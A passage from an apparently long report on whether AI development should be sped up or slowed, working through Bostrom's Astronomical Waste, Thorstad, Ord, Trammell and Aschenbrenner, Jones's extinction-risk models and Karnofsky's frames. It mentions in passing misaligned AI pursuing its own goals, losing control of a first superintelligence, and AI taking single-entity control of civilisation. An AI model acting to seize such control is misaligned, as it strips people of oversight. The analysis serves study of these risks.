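The episode is better evidence that a plan for speed can persist after the reasons for it change. At various times Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because any superintelligence would be good, because nanotechnology would otherwise kill everyone, and because less careful people might get there first. Each reason could have been correct, but if the recommendation stays the same whenever the reasons change, it probably doesn't depend on them. People who want to slow down should have the same worry if they recommend the same length of pause whatever they are told about the risk.

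### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

Yudkowsky had no way to work out how much delay a given gain in safety was worth. Bostrom supplied one in 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper opens with what looks like the strongest possible argument for speed. Stars are burning without anyone using their energy, and if a later civilisation could use it to support happy lives, each year of delay loses all the lives that year's energy could have supported.

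His estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own, goes as follows:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could use each star to power some 10⁴² computer operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once.
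4. All the stars together could run 10³⁸ minds. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives.
5. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Readers who doubt that a computer simulation could be a person can use his conservative estimate instead. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives, dozens of times the number of people who have ever lived.

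These numbers seem to make faster technology more valuable than almost anything else a person could work on. Bringing the colonisation of the supercluster forward by one second would do more good than any ordinary charity. People who aren't utilitarians can agree, as long as they believe that the future lives would be worth living and that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks even these conditions could be relaxed somewhat.

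But the same numbers also measure what humanity would lose by never colonising the supercluster at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Suppose that the good period would last a billion years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth

**1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years.**

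Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because the period could be several billion years long. The huge population estimates that made delay look so terrible don't affect the choice between speed and safety, whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The population multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it cancels, and only the two lengths of time remain.

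Ten million years is also a low estimate of the acceptable delay for a billion-year period, because delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. If waiting would raise the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the break-even rule from the start of this report permits a delay of 0.01 / 0.51 of a billion years, or nearly 20 million years. The figure falls to 10 million only when waiting raises the chance from 99% to 100%.

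Bostrom advises utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. His argument weighs each percentage point of risk against time lost to delay, so it supports going faster if waiting raises the risk. The argument for racing against nanotechnology was of this type. It also made survival the priority, but its assessment of the risks was wrong.

### The exception for people alive now

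Bostrom makes an exception for utilitarians with a person-affecting view. They mostly leave future people out of their calculations, because almost any important choice changes who meets whom and so which children are born. Few particular future people are therefore better or worse off because of what anyone does today.

Suppose first that nobody alive in 2003 will live to enjoy the resources of the stars. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of those 6 billion people, or 240 billion years in all. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Extinction would be a very important problem, but it wouldn't automatically outrank the others.

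There is again a case for speed if some people alive today might survive to benefit, perhaps because a breakthrough stops ageing. They could then gain so much that dying just before the breakthrough would be nearly as great a loss as dying in a catastrophe that prevented it. Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the danger of dying of old age against the danger of extinction, but he does not quantify that balance.

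In 2003, a little under 1% of the world's people died. A year's delay would therefore deprive nearly 1% of living people of their chance at the new era, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save about as many. So if only people alive now count, a one-point reduction in risk is worth roughly a year of delay, compared with 10 million years on the impersonal view.

### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere better

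Bostrom compared two kinds of gain, reaching utopia sooner and being more likely to reach it. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), added a third, reaching a better future. Beckstead called making progress come earlier "speeding up development" and a lasting change in humanity's course a "trajectory change". Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but smaller ones are possible.

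Beckstead has used the light bulb as an example of speeding up progress. If Edison had not invented it, someone else would have a little later. The US Constitution is different because its framers could easily have written another document, and the one they wrote has been hard to change.

With a billion good years ahead, reaching them one year sooner gains one good year. Making every one of them 1% better gains the equivalent of 10 million. An improvement of one part in a billion would match the year's head start, provided it really lasted for the whole period. (Ord later turned comparisons like this into a general framework, in which the value of humanity's future is the area under a curve.)

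Beckstead's category includes bad trajectories drastic enough to count as existential catastrophes, but it also covers smaller losses. If a society survives for a billion years with institutions that make life 10% worse than it could have been, it loses the equivalent of 100 million good years without coming close to extinction. So even someone who is sure that humanity will survive has to ask what kind of society a hurried project would leave behind. Speed might also improve the trajectory, for example if the people in the lead have better values than those behind them. Beckstead's distinction doesn't settle which effect is larger, but it does mean that a faster route can't be judged only by how soon it arrives.

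In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead compares this to conservation, which matters more if more people will live with the results. If many people will live in the distant future, it is important that their lives go well. A reader can accept this without believing we need to create extra people.

A critic might reject several of the dissertation's assumptions. Beckstead assumes, roughly, that the value of history depends on how well each period goes, that additional good lives make it better, that when something happens doesn't matter in itself, and that a 1% chance of a benefit is worth 1% of that benefit. He defends the last assumption least confidently. Applied without limit, it leads to what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Rejecting fanaticism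 conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. Beckstead offers no solution, and recommends that people keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

This difficulty is more serious for some uses of Bostrom's argument than for others. A one-percentage-point change in the chance of extinction is an ordinary probability, like those people weigh when deciding on surgery. The reasoning is much more questionable when used to justify delaying a cure for ageing by a year for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the far future.

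### A danger that never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning for the sake of argument but challenges the assumption that the future will be long. People who call for safety often say that the risk of extinction is very high. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that if the risk stays high, the future is probably short, so there is less to protect.

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century has the same value, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. At r = 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two and a 51% chance of surviving three. Adding up all these chances gives

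**0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = (1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4 centuries.**

Bostrom's billion years have become four hundred. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk from 20% to 19% and leave all later risks unchanged. Surviving this century is worth the century itself plus the expected four after it, or five in all. One more percentage point of survival is therefore worth

**0.01 × 5 centuries = 0.05 centuries = 5 years.**

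On these assumptions, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of delay instead of 10 million. That is close to the roughly one year it is worth on the person-affecting view, even though the model counts every future person in full. The value of a one-point cut falls as r rises, so a higher risk makes the problem less urgent in one sense. At a risk of 2% per century, the cut would be worth 50 years.

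More optimistic assumptions raise the figure but leave it far below Bostrom's. If the second century from now is four times as valuable as the first, the third nine times as valuable, and so on, a one-point cut is worth 225 years at today's quality. An action that somehow reduced the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add only about 56 years to the expected future.

In this model, a pause that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would still be worth about fifty years of delay, so Thorstad's objection leaves room for an effective pause of a few years. But it rules out justifying a long delay by pointing to billions of years ahead while also assuming that humanity will probably be gone within a few centuries.

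One reply is that the danger may pass. Humanity has survived for thousands of centuries, which would be almost impossible at 20% each, so the high risk must be recent if it exists at all. Perhaps it will also be temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. His formula for it gives the following values for a one-point cut this century, if the risk stays at 20% until the dangerous period ends:

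| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 81 years | 18 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 800 years | 140 years | 19 years | 5 years |
| 0.01% | 8,000 years | 1,350 years | 150 years | 5 years |

The reply works only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive to reach the safe period, so it hardly matters how safe that period would be. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the hypothesis as needing less than fifty centuries of high risk, followed by risk below 1% per century. Bostrom's result needs much stricter limits. For a one-percentage-point cut in risk to be worth 10 million years of delay, the danger would have to end with this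 century and the later risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

The percentage point raises a related problem. *Summary*, a digest of another of Thorstad's papers, distinguishes risk per century from total risk over a long period. Bostrom's calculation needs a one-point improvement in the chance of enjoying the whole billion years. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long requires the average risk to stay below about one in two million per century. Preventing one disaster this century is not enough unless something else keeps people safe afterwards.

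Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such safety are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce risk so much or so soon. Moving to other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach settlers on Mars.

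A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post presenting Thorstad's argument, expected richer and smarter societies to spend more on staying alive, as long as the extra safety was worth the money. The commenter also objected that 0.01% per century is not an especially low risk for a society with that much to lose. Thorstad's answer to such arguments is that safety benefits everyone, so each country has reason to let others pay for it. Both the commenter's case and Thorstad's answer seem right, and together they leave the later risk very uncertain.

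In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. That may be the most important case for anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a utopia. If a superintelligence could keep humanity safe for a billion years, almost everything would depend on the first one, and Bostrom's large exchange rate would again apply to the risk of getting it wrong. If it couldn't, the utopia would probably be short-lived, and the value of caution would depend mostly on the next few centuries.

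### Effects that nobody can predict

All these calculations assume that an action today makes a lasting difference. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examined the objection that, however much the far future matters, effects on it are so hard to predict that people should base their decisions on nearer effects.

To put the objection into numbers like Thorstad's, suppose each year has a one in a thousand chance of an unrelated event that cancels any difference an action made. The difference then lasts 1,000 years on average, even if civilisation lasts a billion. An action that added one percentage point to the chance of a good future would be worth ten years of delay.

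Extinction is less vulnerable to this objection than most outcomes, because no later event can bring humanity back. The difference between surviving and dying out disappears only if humanity would have died out later anyway, a possibility Thorstad's model already includes. A constitution or a moral tradition is much easier to overwrite, so the objection applies more strongly to Beckstead's smaller trajectory changes. It also applies to speed, since a ten-year head start may disappear within a century if every route runs into the same obstacle and the late starters catch up there.

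In Tarsney's models, people who simply maximise expected value can still put the far future first, but on some plausible assumptions their case depends on very small chances of enormous payoffs, which brings back the problem Beckstead left unsolved. Reducing this century's risk avoids that problem if the benefits to people alive now would also justify it. But arguing for a slowdown on these grounds still requires a forecast of whether it would reduce the risk at all, and neither Bostrom's arithmetic nor Thorstad's can provide one.

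## 2020 to 2024: Whether faster progress lengthens or shortens the future

*Astronomical Waste* and the replies to it assume that reaching a better future sooner has some value, and disagree about how much. Between 2020 and 2024, a philosopher and three economists asked whether it has any. Faster progress could get humanity through a dangerous period before a catastrophe happens, or it could just make a fatal invention arrive sooner.

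### A year sooner, and a year lost

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) begins with a graph of the quality of human life over time. The curve mostly rises, with some dips. If a burst of effort put everything, including science, institutions and morals, a year ahead of where it would have been, the whole curve would move a year to the left. Because it slopes upwards, people at most later dates would be better off. This is a standard economic argument for progress. Ord objects that the curve has to end somewhere, and that people who make the argument rarely consider where it ends.

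Take a civilisation with five years left, in which life is worth 10 points this year and improves by 10 points a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| A year ahead, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | none | 140 |

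Being a year ahead means skipping the year worth 10. If the end has a fixed date, people get a year worth 60 in its place, for a net gain of 50 points. If progress itself brings about the end, they get no replacement year and lose 10 points, because they have one fewer year even though each year they live through is better than it would have been.

The sun burning out or an asteroid strike would end humanity's future at a fixed time, however fast we progress. Progress could bring other ends closer, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decay into bureaucracy. Ord doesn't try to say which kind is more likely. Historians have shown that progress improved people's lives, but we can't tell from that evidence whether progress has also shortened humanity's future. Economists usually miss the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better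 later year to borrow from, which Ord compares to a Ponzi scheme.

In a footnote he suggests a way to save the case for speed. Let q be the chance that the end date is fixed, v₀ the value of a present year and v₁ the value of a final one. Being a year ahead gains v₁ − v₀ if the date is fixed and loses v₀ if it moves, so the expected gain is

**q(v₁ − v₀) − (1 − q)v₀ = qv₁ − v₀.**

This is positive when q is greater than v₀/v₁. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a chance of a fixed end above 10% is enough. In the five-year example, the threshold is one in six.

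Anyone who expects a utopia should find that condition fairly easy to meet. But the gain is small, because advancing progress by a year replaces one present year with one late year, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Advancing progress is also hard. Ord guesses that moving everything forward by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

A permanent speed-up has larger effects. Suppose society achieves in every 100 years what would have taken 101. If progress also determines when humanity ends, humanity goes through the same history about 1% faster and loses about 1% of its value. Over a million years, the loss equals the value of nearly 10,000 average years. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends the time it saves at its final level of value, which is a gain as long as that level is above the average. Ord doubts that anyone has many opportunities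 to speed up progress permanently. People invented agriculture independently in at least five places, so whoever invented it first probably only made it arrive earlier.

### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

The gloomy case has an exception if being a year ahead also means skipping a year of danger. Whether it does depends on the kind of risk, and Bostrom distinguished two kinds in 2014. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, like the risk of living beside thousands of nuclear missiles. People face a transition risk once, when they pass from one condition to another, as they might when they switch on the first superintelligence. Leaving a dangerous condition a year early avoids a year of state risk, but reaching a dangerous transition a year early doesn't reduce the transition risk.

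In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model state risk mathematically. They first assume that the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a human-caused catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three 50-year stages of technology before it is safe, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.2% a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.30, and the chance of getting through is 74%. If progress goes twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, H falls to 0.15, and the chance rises to 86%.

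Yet doubling the speed of progress raises the chance of catastrophe over the first 50 years from 4.9% to 9.5%, because the most dangerous stage arrives sooner. People living through those years could reasonably, but in this example wrongly, conclude that faster progress made catastrophe more likely overall.

Stopping in the first stage would look safe for a while. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again.

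The result holds for any set of stages, as long as the hazard depends only on technology. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for H to be finite, going faster improves the odds of survival. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and going faster can't make it more likely.

Faster progress can still bring the catastrophe forward. Standing still at a hazard of 0.01% a year gives humanity 10,000 more years on average, while rushing to a permanent hazard of 1% gives it little more than 100. The chance of surviving for ever is zero either way, but most people would care about losing the other 9,900 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases. The effect is the same as Ord's moving end date, but on a much larger scale.

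A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online forum post, made a similar objection. If risk is low now but would become very high before falling again, stopping progress may be better than continuing, depending on how long the safe period afterward would last. Suppose humanity would survive 10,000 years on average if it stopped, and continuing had a 90% chance of killing everyone. If the safe period would last 50,000 years, continuing gives only 5,000 years in expectation, so stopping is better. If it would last a million years, continuing gives 100,000 and is better.

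### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The mathematics so far gives no reason to expect that later stages will be safe. Aschenbrenner offered one in a first version of the paper in 2020. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) reprints an extract in which he argues that people value life more as they grow richer, and so put more resources into protecting it. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year is more likely to give up a tenth of it to avoid a small risk of death than someone who lives on $1,000, because they need that tenth less and have a more comfortable life to lose.

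In the 2024 model, technology sets the most that society can consume, and a planner decides how much of that to sacrifice for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease surveillance. The hazard rate is

**constant × A^α × x^β,**

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. New technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does nothing. But β is larger than α, which means that the planner can always reduce the danger by holding consumption where it was and spending everything new on safety.

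How much the planner sacrifices depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

The planner lets the hazard rise while people are poor, then brings it down by spending heavily on safety once they are rich. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for inequality and pollution. Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the total hazard over time grows without limit.

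In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start in 1949 and set γ at 1.5, economic growth at 2% and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is worth having, but it is small compared with the remaining risk. A 65% chance corresponds to an H of 0.43, and the ten-year leap lowers H by only 0.011. Safety work that cut the hazard by a tenth at every date would add about 2.9 percentage points to the chance, four times as much as the leap.

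### If the planner doesn't respond

All this assumes a planner who responds to danger roughly as an economist would recommend. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. But the planner must weigh the whole world's consumption against its safety and be able to enforce the decision.

No such planner exists. In 2019, an early reader of Aschenbrenner's draft commented on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries, however rich, buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), say that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from falling. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that market structure, resource constraints and institutions affect how developers balance speed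 and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

Thorstad objected to the 2020 version on different grounds, according to the *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*. That version tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version ties risk to technology and claims to escape the criticism. It does answer the objection as stated, but it still assumes that β is larger than α, so that money can always buy enough protection against whatever people invent next. If some invention lets one person kill everyone and no defence works at any price, growing richer doesn't help. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in 2020 that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if larger economies are much more dangerous and research runs into diminishing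 returns.

### Speeding up protection alone

The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a formula in which this condition fails. For illustration, suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, and n is 1 now, 2 in a century, 3 in two centuries and so on. Safety measures divide the hazard by n², while new technology multiplies it by the square root of n. The hazards over all time then add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%.

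If only the technology speeds up, so that it multiplies the hazard by n^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of surviving forever drops to zero. If the safety measures speed up instead, so that they divide the hazard by n³, the chance rises to 94%.

Differential progress means speeding up protective kinds of progress relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed a version for technology in 2002, and Ord regards it as the natural fallback if the general case for progress fails. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord points out that if advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing the whole. He suspects this could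 mean favouring moral and institutional progress, and perhaps delaying economic growth, science and technology.

Protective research is difficult to separate from dangerous research, since learning how a virus spreads helps both vaccine makers and attackers. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in the 1950s that invention can hardly be separated from the science underneath it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which quotes him, nevertheless suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect, since even a modest lead for protection would improve the odds in the example above.

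### When each advance carries its own risk

Suppose instead that making new things is dangerous but living with them afterwards is safe. If humanity has ten risky experiments ahead, each with a 1% chance of causing human extinction, it has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether it runs them over a decade or a century.

Speed matters only if it changes the risk of each experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), for how steeply the yearly danger rises with the pace of development:

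- If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years. The odds stay at 90%.
- If ζ is 2, doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, and so each experiment twice as dangerous. The odds fall to 82%.
- If ζ is ½, each experiment becomes safer, and the odds rise to about 93%.

Faster development looks better again if a planner responds to danger. The planner sees more danger each year and tightens the rules, and the tighter rules can outweigh the extra danger. For a brief acceleration, the dividing line moves from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β and γ are both 2, the line is at 3, so doubling the pace would raise the total risk only if it made each year more than eight times as dangerous.

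As the paper points out, this depends on the generous assumption that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. The dividing line also moves only once the planner has begun to spend on safety. In the paper's simulation, that doesn't happen for another 25 years or so, and until then the line stays at 1.

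In a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes their reasoning that standing still is never safest if there is any state risk (the danger of remaining at a given level of technology), but that the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The post tells executives that they can escape risk by moving faster but not by waiting.

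That doesn't follow, because a rate above zero may still be slower than today's. Suppose humanity needs 100 years at 2% growth to reach safety, and faces a state risk of 0.1% a year on the way. Add a transition risk that rises with the square of the growth rate. The chances of getting through are:

| Growth rate | Years needed | State risk only | With 0.1% a year of transition risk at 2% growth | With 0.4% a year of transition risk at 2% growth |
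| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 200 | 82% | 78% | 67% |
| 2% | 100 | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 4% | 50 | 95% | 78% | 43% |

Faster progress is always better if state risk is the only risk. If there is also a little transition risk, today's 2% rate of progress is about right. With more transition risk, humanity should slow to 1% but not stop.

### Jones's planner and the price of a year

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In the American figures he starts from, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

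In his first model, each year that a planner runs AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that risk is an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption, so the planner continues because the gain is larger. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

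| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer if humanity survives. If γ is 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, and the planner stops after less than five years.

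If the risk is 2% a year, the planner never turns the AI on, whichever γ is correct, because one more year would lose 12% of consumption and gain 10%. Even at 1.5%, the logarithmic planner runs it for under seven years instead of 40. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, so the table can't be used to decide how long to run a real AI. It does show that someone who is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 2% can't tell whether to start.

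His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the outset. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner discounts at 1% a year before allowing for deaths. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

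| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly worth more than rapid growth because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling, but the value of longer lives has no such ceiling. For γ = 2, each person's prospects without AI are worth 325 years of present consumption. Fast growth alone raises that to only 342, while fast growth with half the deaths raises it to 458. A planner will therefore accept an existential risk of up to 1 − 325/458, or 29%. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explains that whether people die of cancer or from AI, only the total risk matters.

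Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though Jones notes that many people would see the first as worse. Counting future people more heavily doesn't necessarily make the planner cautious. With γ at 2, cutting the discount rate close to zero lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption to 3.1%. But if mortality also halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

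The more serious problem is that the planner can choose AI only now or never, so without the gamble nobody ever gets the longer lives. Suppose people could instead wait ten years at ordinary growth and then adopt the same AI safely. For γ = 2, waiting is worth about 431 years of consumption, against 458 for an AI that is safe today. Taking the gamble now is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 5.8%, instead of 29%. If the risk today is 10%, a ten-year wait that halves it roughly breaks even. Jones mentions in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until people can make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends his model, considers pauses and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, reports that a pause is optimal in some cases.

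In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% chance of extinction within about ten years and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. At the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. The best policy in his main case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

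Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the right amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety. Such spending is another form of differential progress, since it pays for protection without requiring AI to slow down.

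His most recent work weakens the case for gambling. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks nobody has automated will hold back growth for some time, while a capable AI in the wrong hands could do great harm by breaking one weak link, such as the security of a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the forecast in its title from this essay. Slower growth matters a great deal in the first model. If AI added 5% a year to consumption instead of 10%, a 1% yearly risk would already be too high, even with logarithmic utility.

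### What makes speed good or bad in each model

These models address somewhat different questions. Jones's first model covers how far to go with AI but offers little guidance on how fast. In it, each step carries the same risk whenever people take it (the case of ζ = 1), so taking the steps slowly doesn't reduce the total risk. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make each step safer. Jones leaves out this possibility, which is the main reason for a pause, so his results can't show that a pause is pointless.

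| Model | Speed is good if | Speed is bad if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | The end date is fixed, or might be, and late years are much better than present ones | Progress brings the end forward |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | The world becomes safe later, and protection keeps pace | Protection lags, or the world never becomes safe and catastrophe just comes sooner |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, transition risk | Danger rises less than in proportion to the pace, or policy responds strongly | Danger rises more than in proportion and policy responds weakly |
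| Jones | Extra consumption stays valuable, or AI saves many lives that would otherwise be lost | The risk is high, or waiting would lower it |

The same technology can involve both kinds of risk. Once an AI that can help design pathogens is widely available, the risk of misuse lasts until someone builds good defences, so building them quickly clearly helps. Losing control of the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. The most important number for that risk is probably ζ, which nobody has measured. It would be above 1 if developers who hurry build the next system before they have found the faults in the last one, and below 1 if one set of safeguards could cover many systems at once.

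## 2021 to 2025: The public case for building advanced AI quickly

The public argument over speed took place in blog posts and manifestos, many by people who ran or invested in AI companies. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote an early and influential example, *The "most important century" blog post series*.

Karnofsky expected AI that could automate research. He explains that for most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, including ideas for growing more food. This loop broke about two hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that do research could restore it, since a richer economy could build more of them. Progress would then accelerate, perhaps until it reached physical limits within the century. He put the chance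 of AI this transformative at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, though these dates now look late.

He thought the result could be "a radical utopia, dystopia, or anything in between". One of his examples is digital people, conscious minds that run as software. They could live without disease or poverty, but whoever controlled their virtual world could hold absolute power over them.

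### High stakes without a direction

Karnofsky ended the series with a call to vigilance rather than speed, because he couldn't tell which actions would make the good outcome more likely. If the future is a thousand times more valuable than people thought, the benefit of improving its odds and the harm of worsening them are both a thousand times greater, but that doesn't show which policies would improve them.

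In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) describes two ways of thinking about the choice. In the caution frame, the danger comes from building powerful AI too fast. The worst result is misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals at humanity's expense. The next worst is a scramble in which rival groups with very advanced technology expand as fast as they can, and perhaps go to war, because whoever hesitates permanently loses influence. Negotiated limits would be better, and a long period of reflection before anyone did something irreversible would be best. People who think this way want to build trust between the great powers and discourage heavy investment in AI research.

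In the competition frame, the most important question is which country or company automates research first, because it may make many of the decisions that follow. On this view, people should help a democratic or wise one go faster. Founding a new AI company can look essential in this frame, even though it can look reckless in the other frame.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than avoiding a disaster that nobody intends, and because people are too sure who the good ones are. Speeding up one's own side also tends to pay well. These are reasons to distrust one's enthusiasm for a race, but it may still matter who wins.

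The case for speed depends heavily on how hard it is to build AI that does what people want. Karnofsky cites an informal survey that went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Who wins the race to build advanced AI matters a great deal if alignment is easy, but winning would benefit no one if alignment is nearly impossible. Someone who fears misaligned AI might even want one careful country to hurry now, so that it has a large enough lead to slow down later. That plan works only if the country does slow down and its rivals don't speed up in response.

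### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. (The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes some of the baffled replies.) The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and many of whose members worry about AI. Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. In July he and another pseudonymous writer explained the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue roughly as follows:

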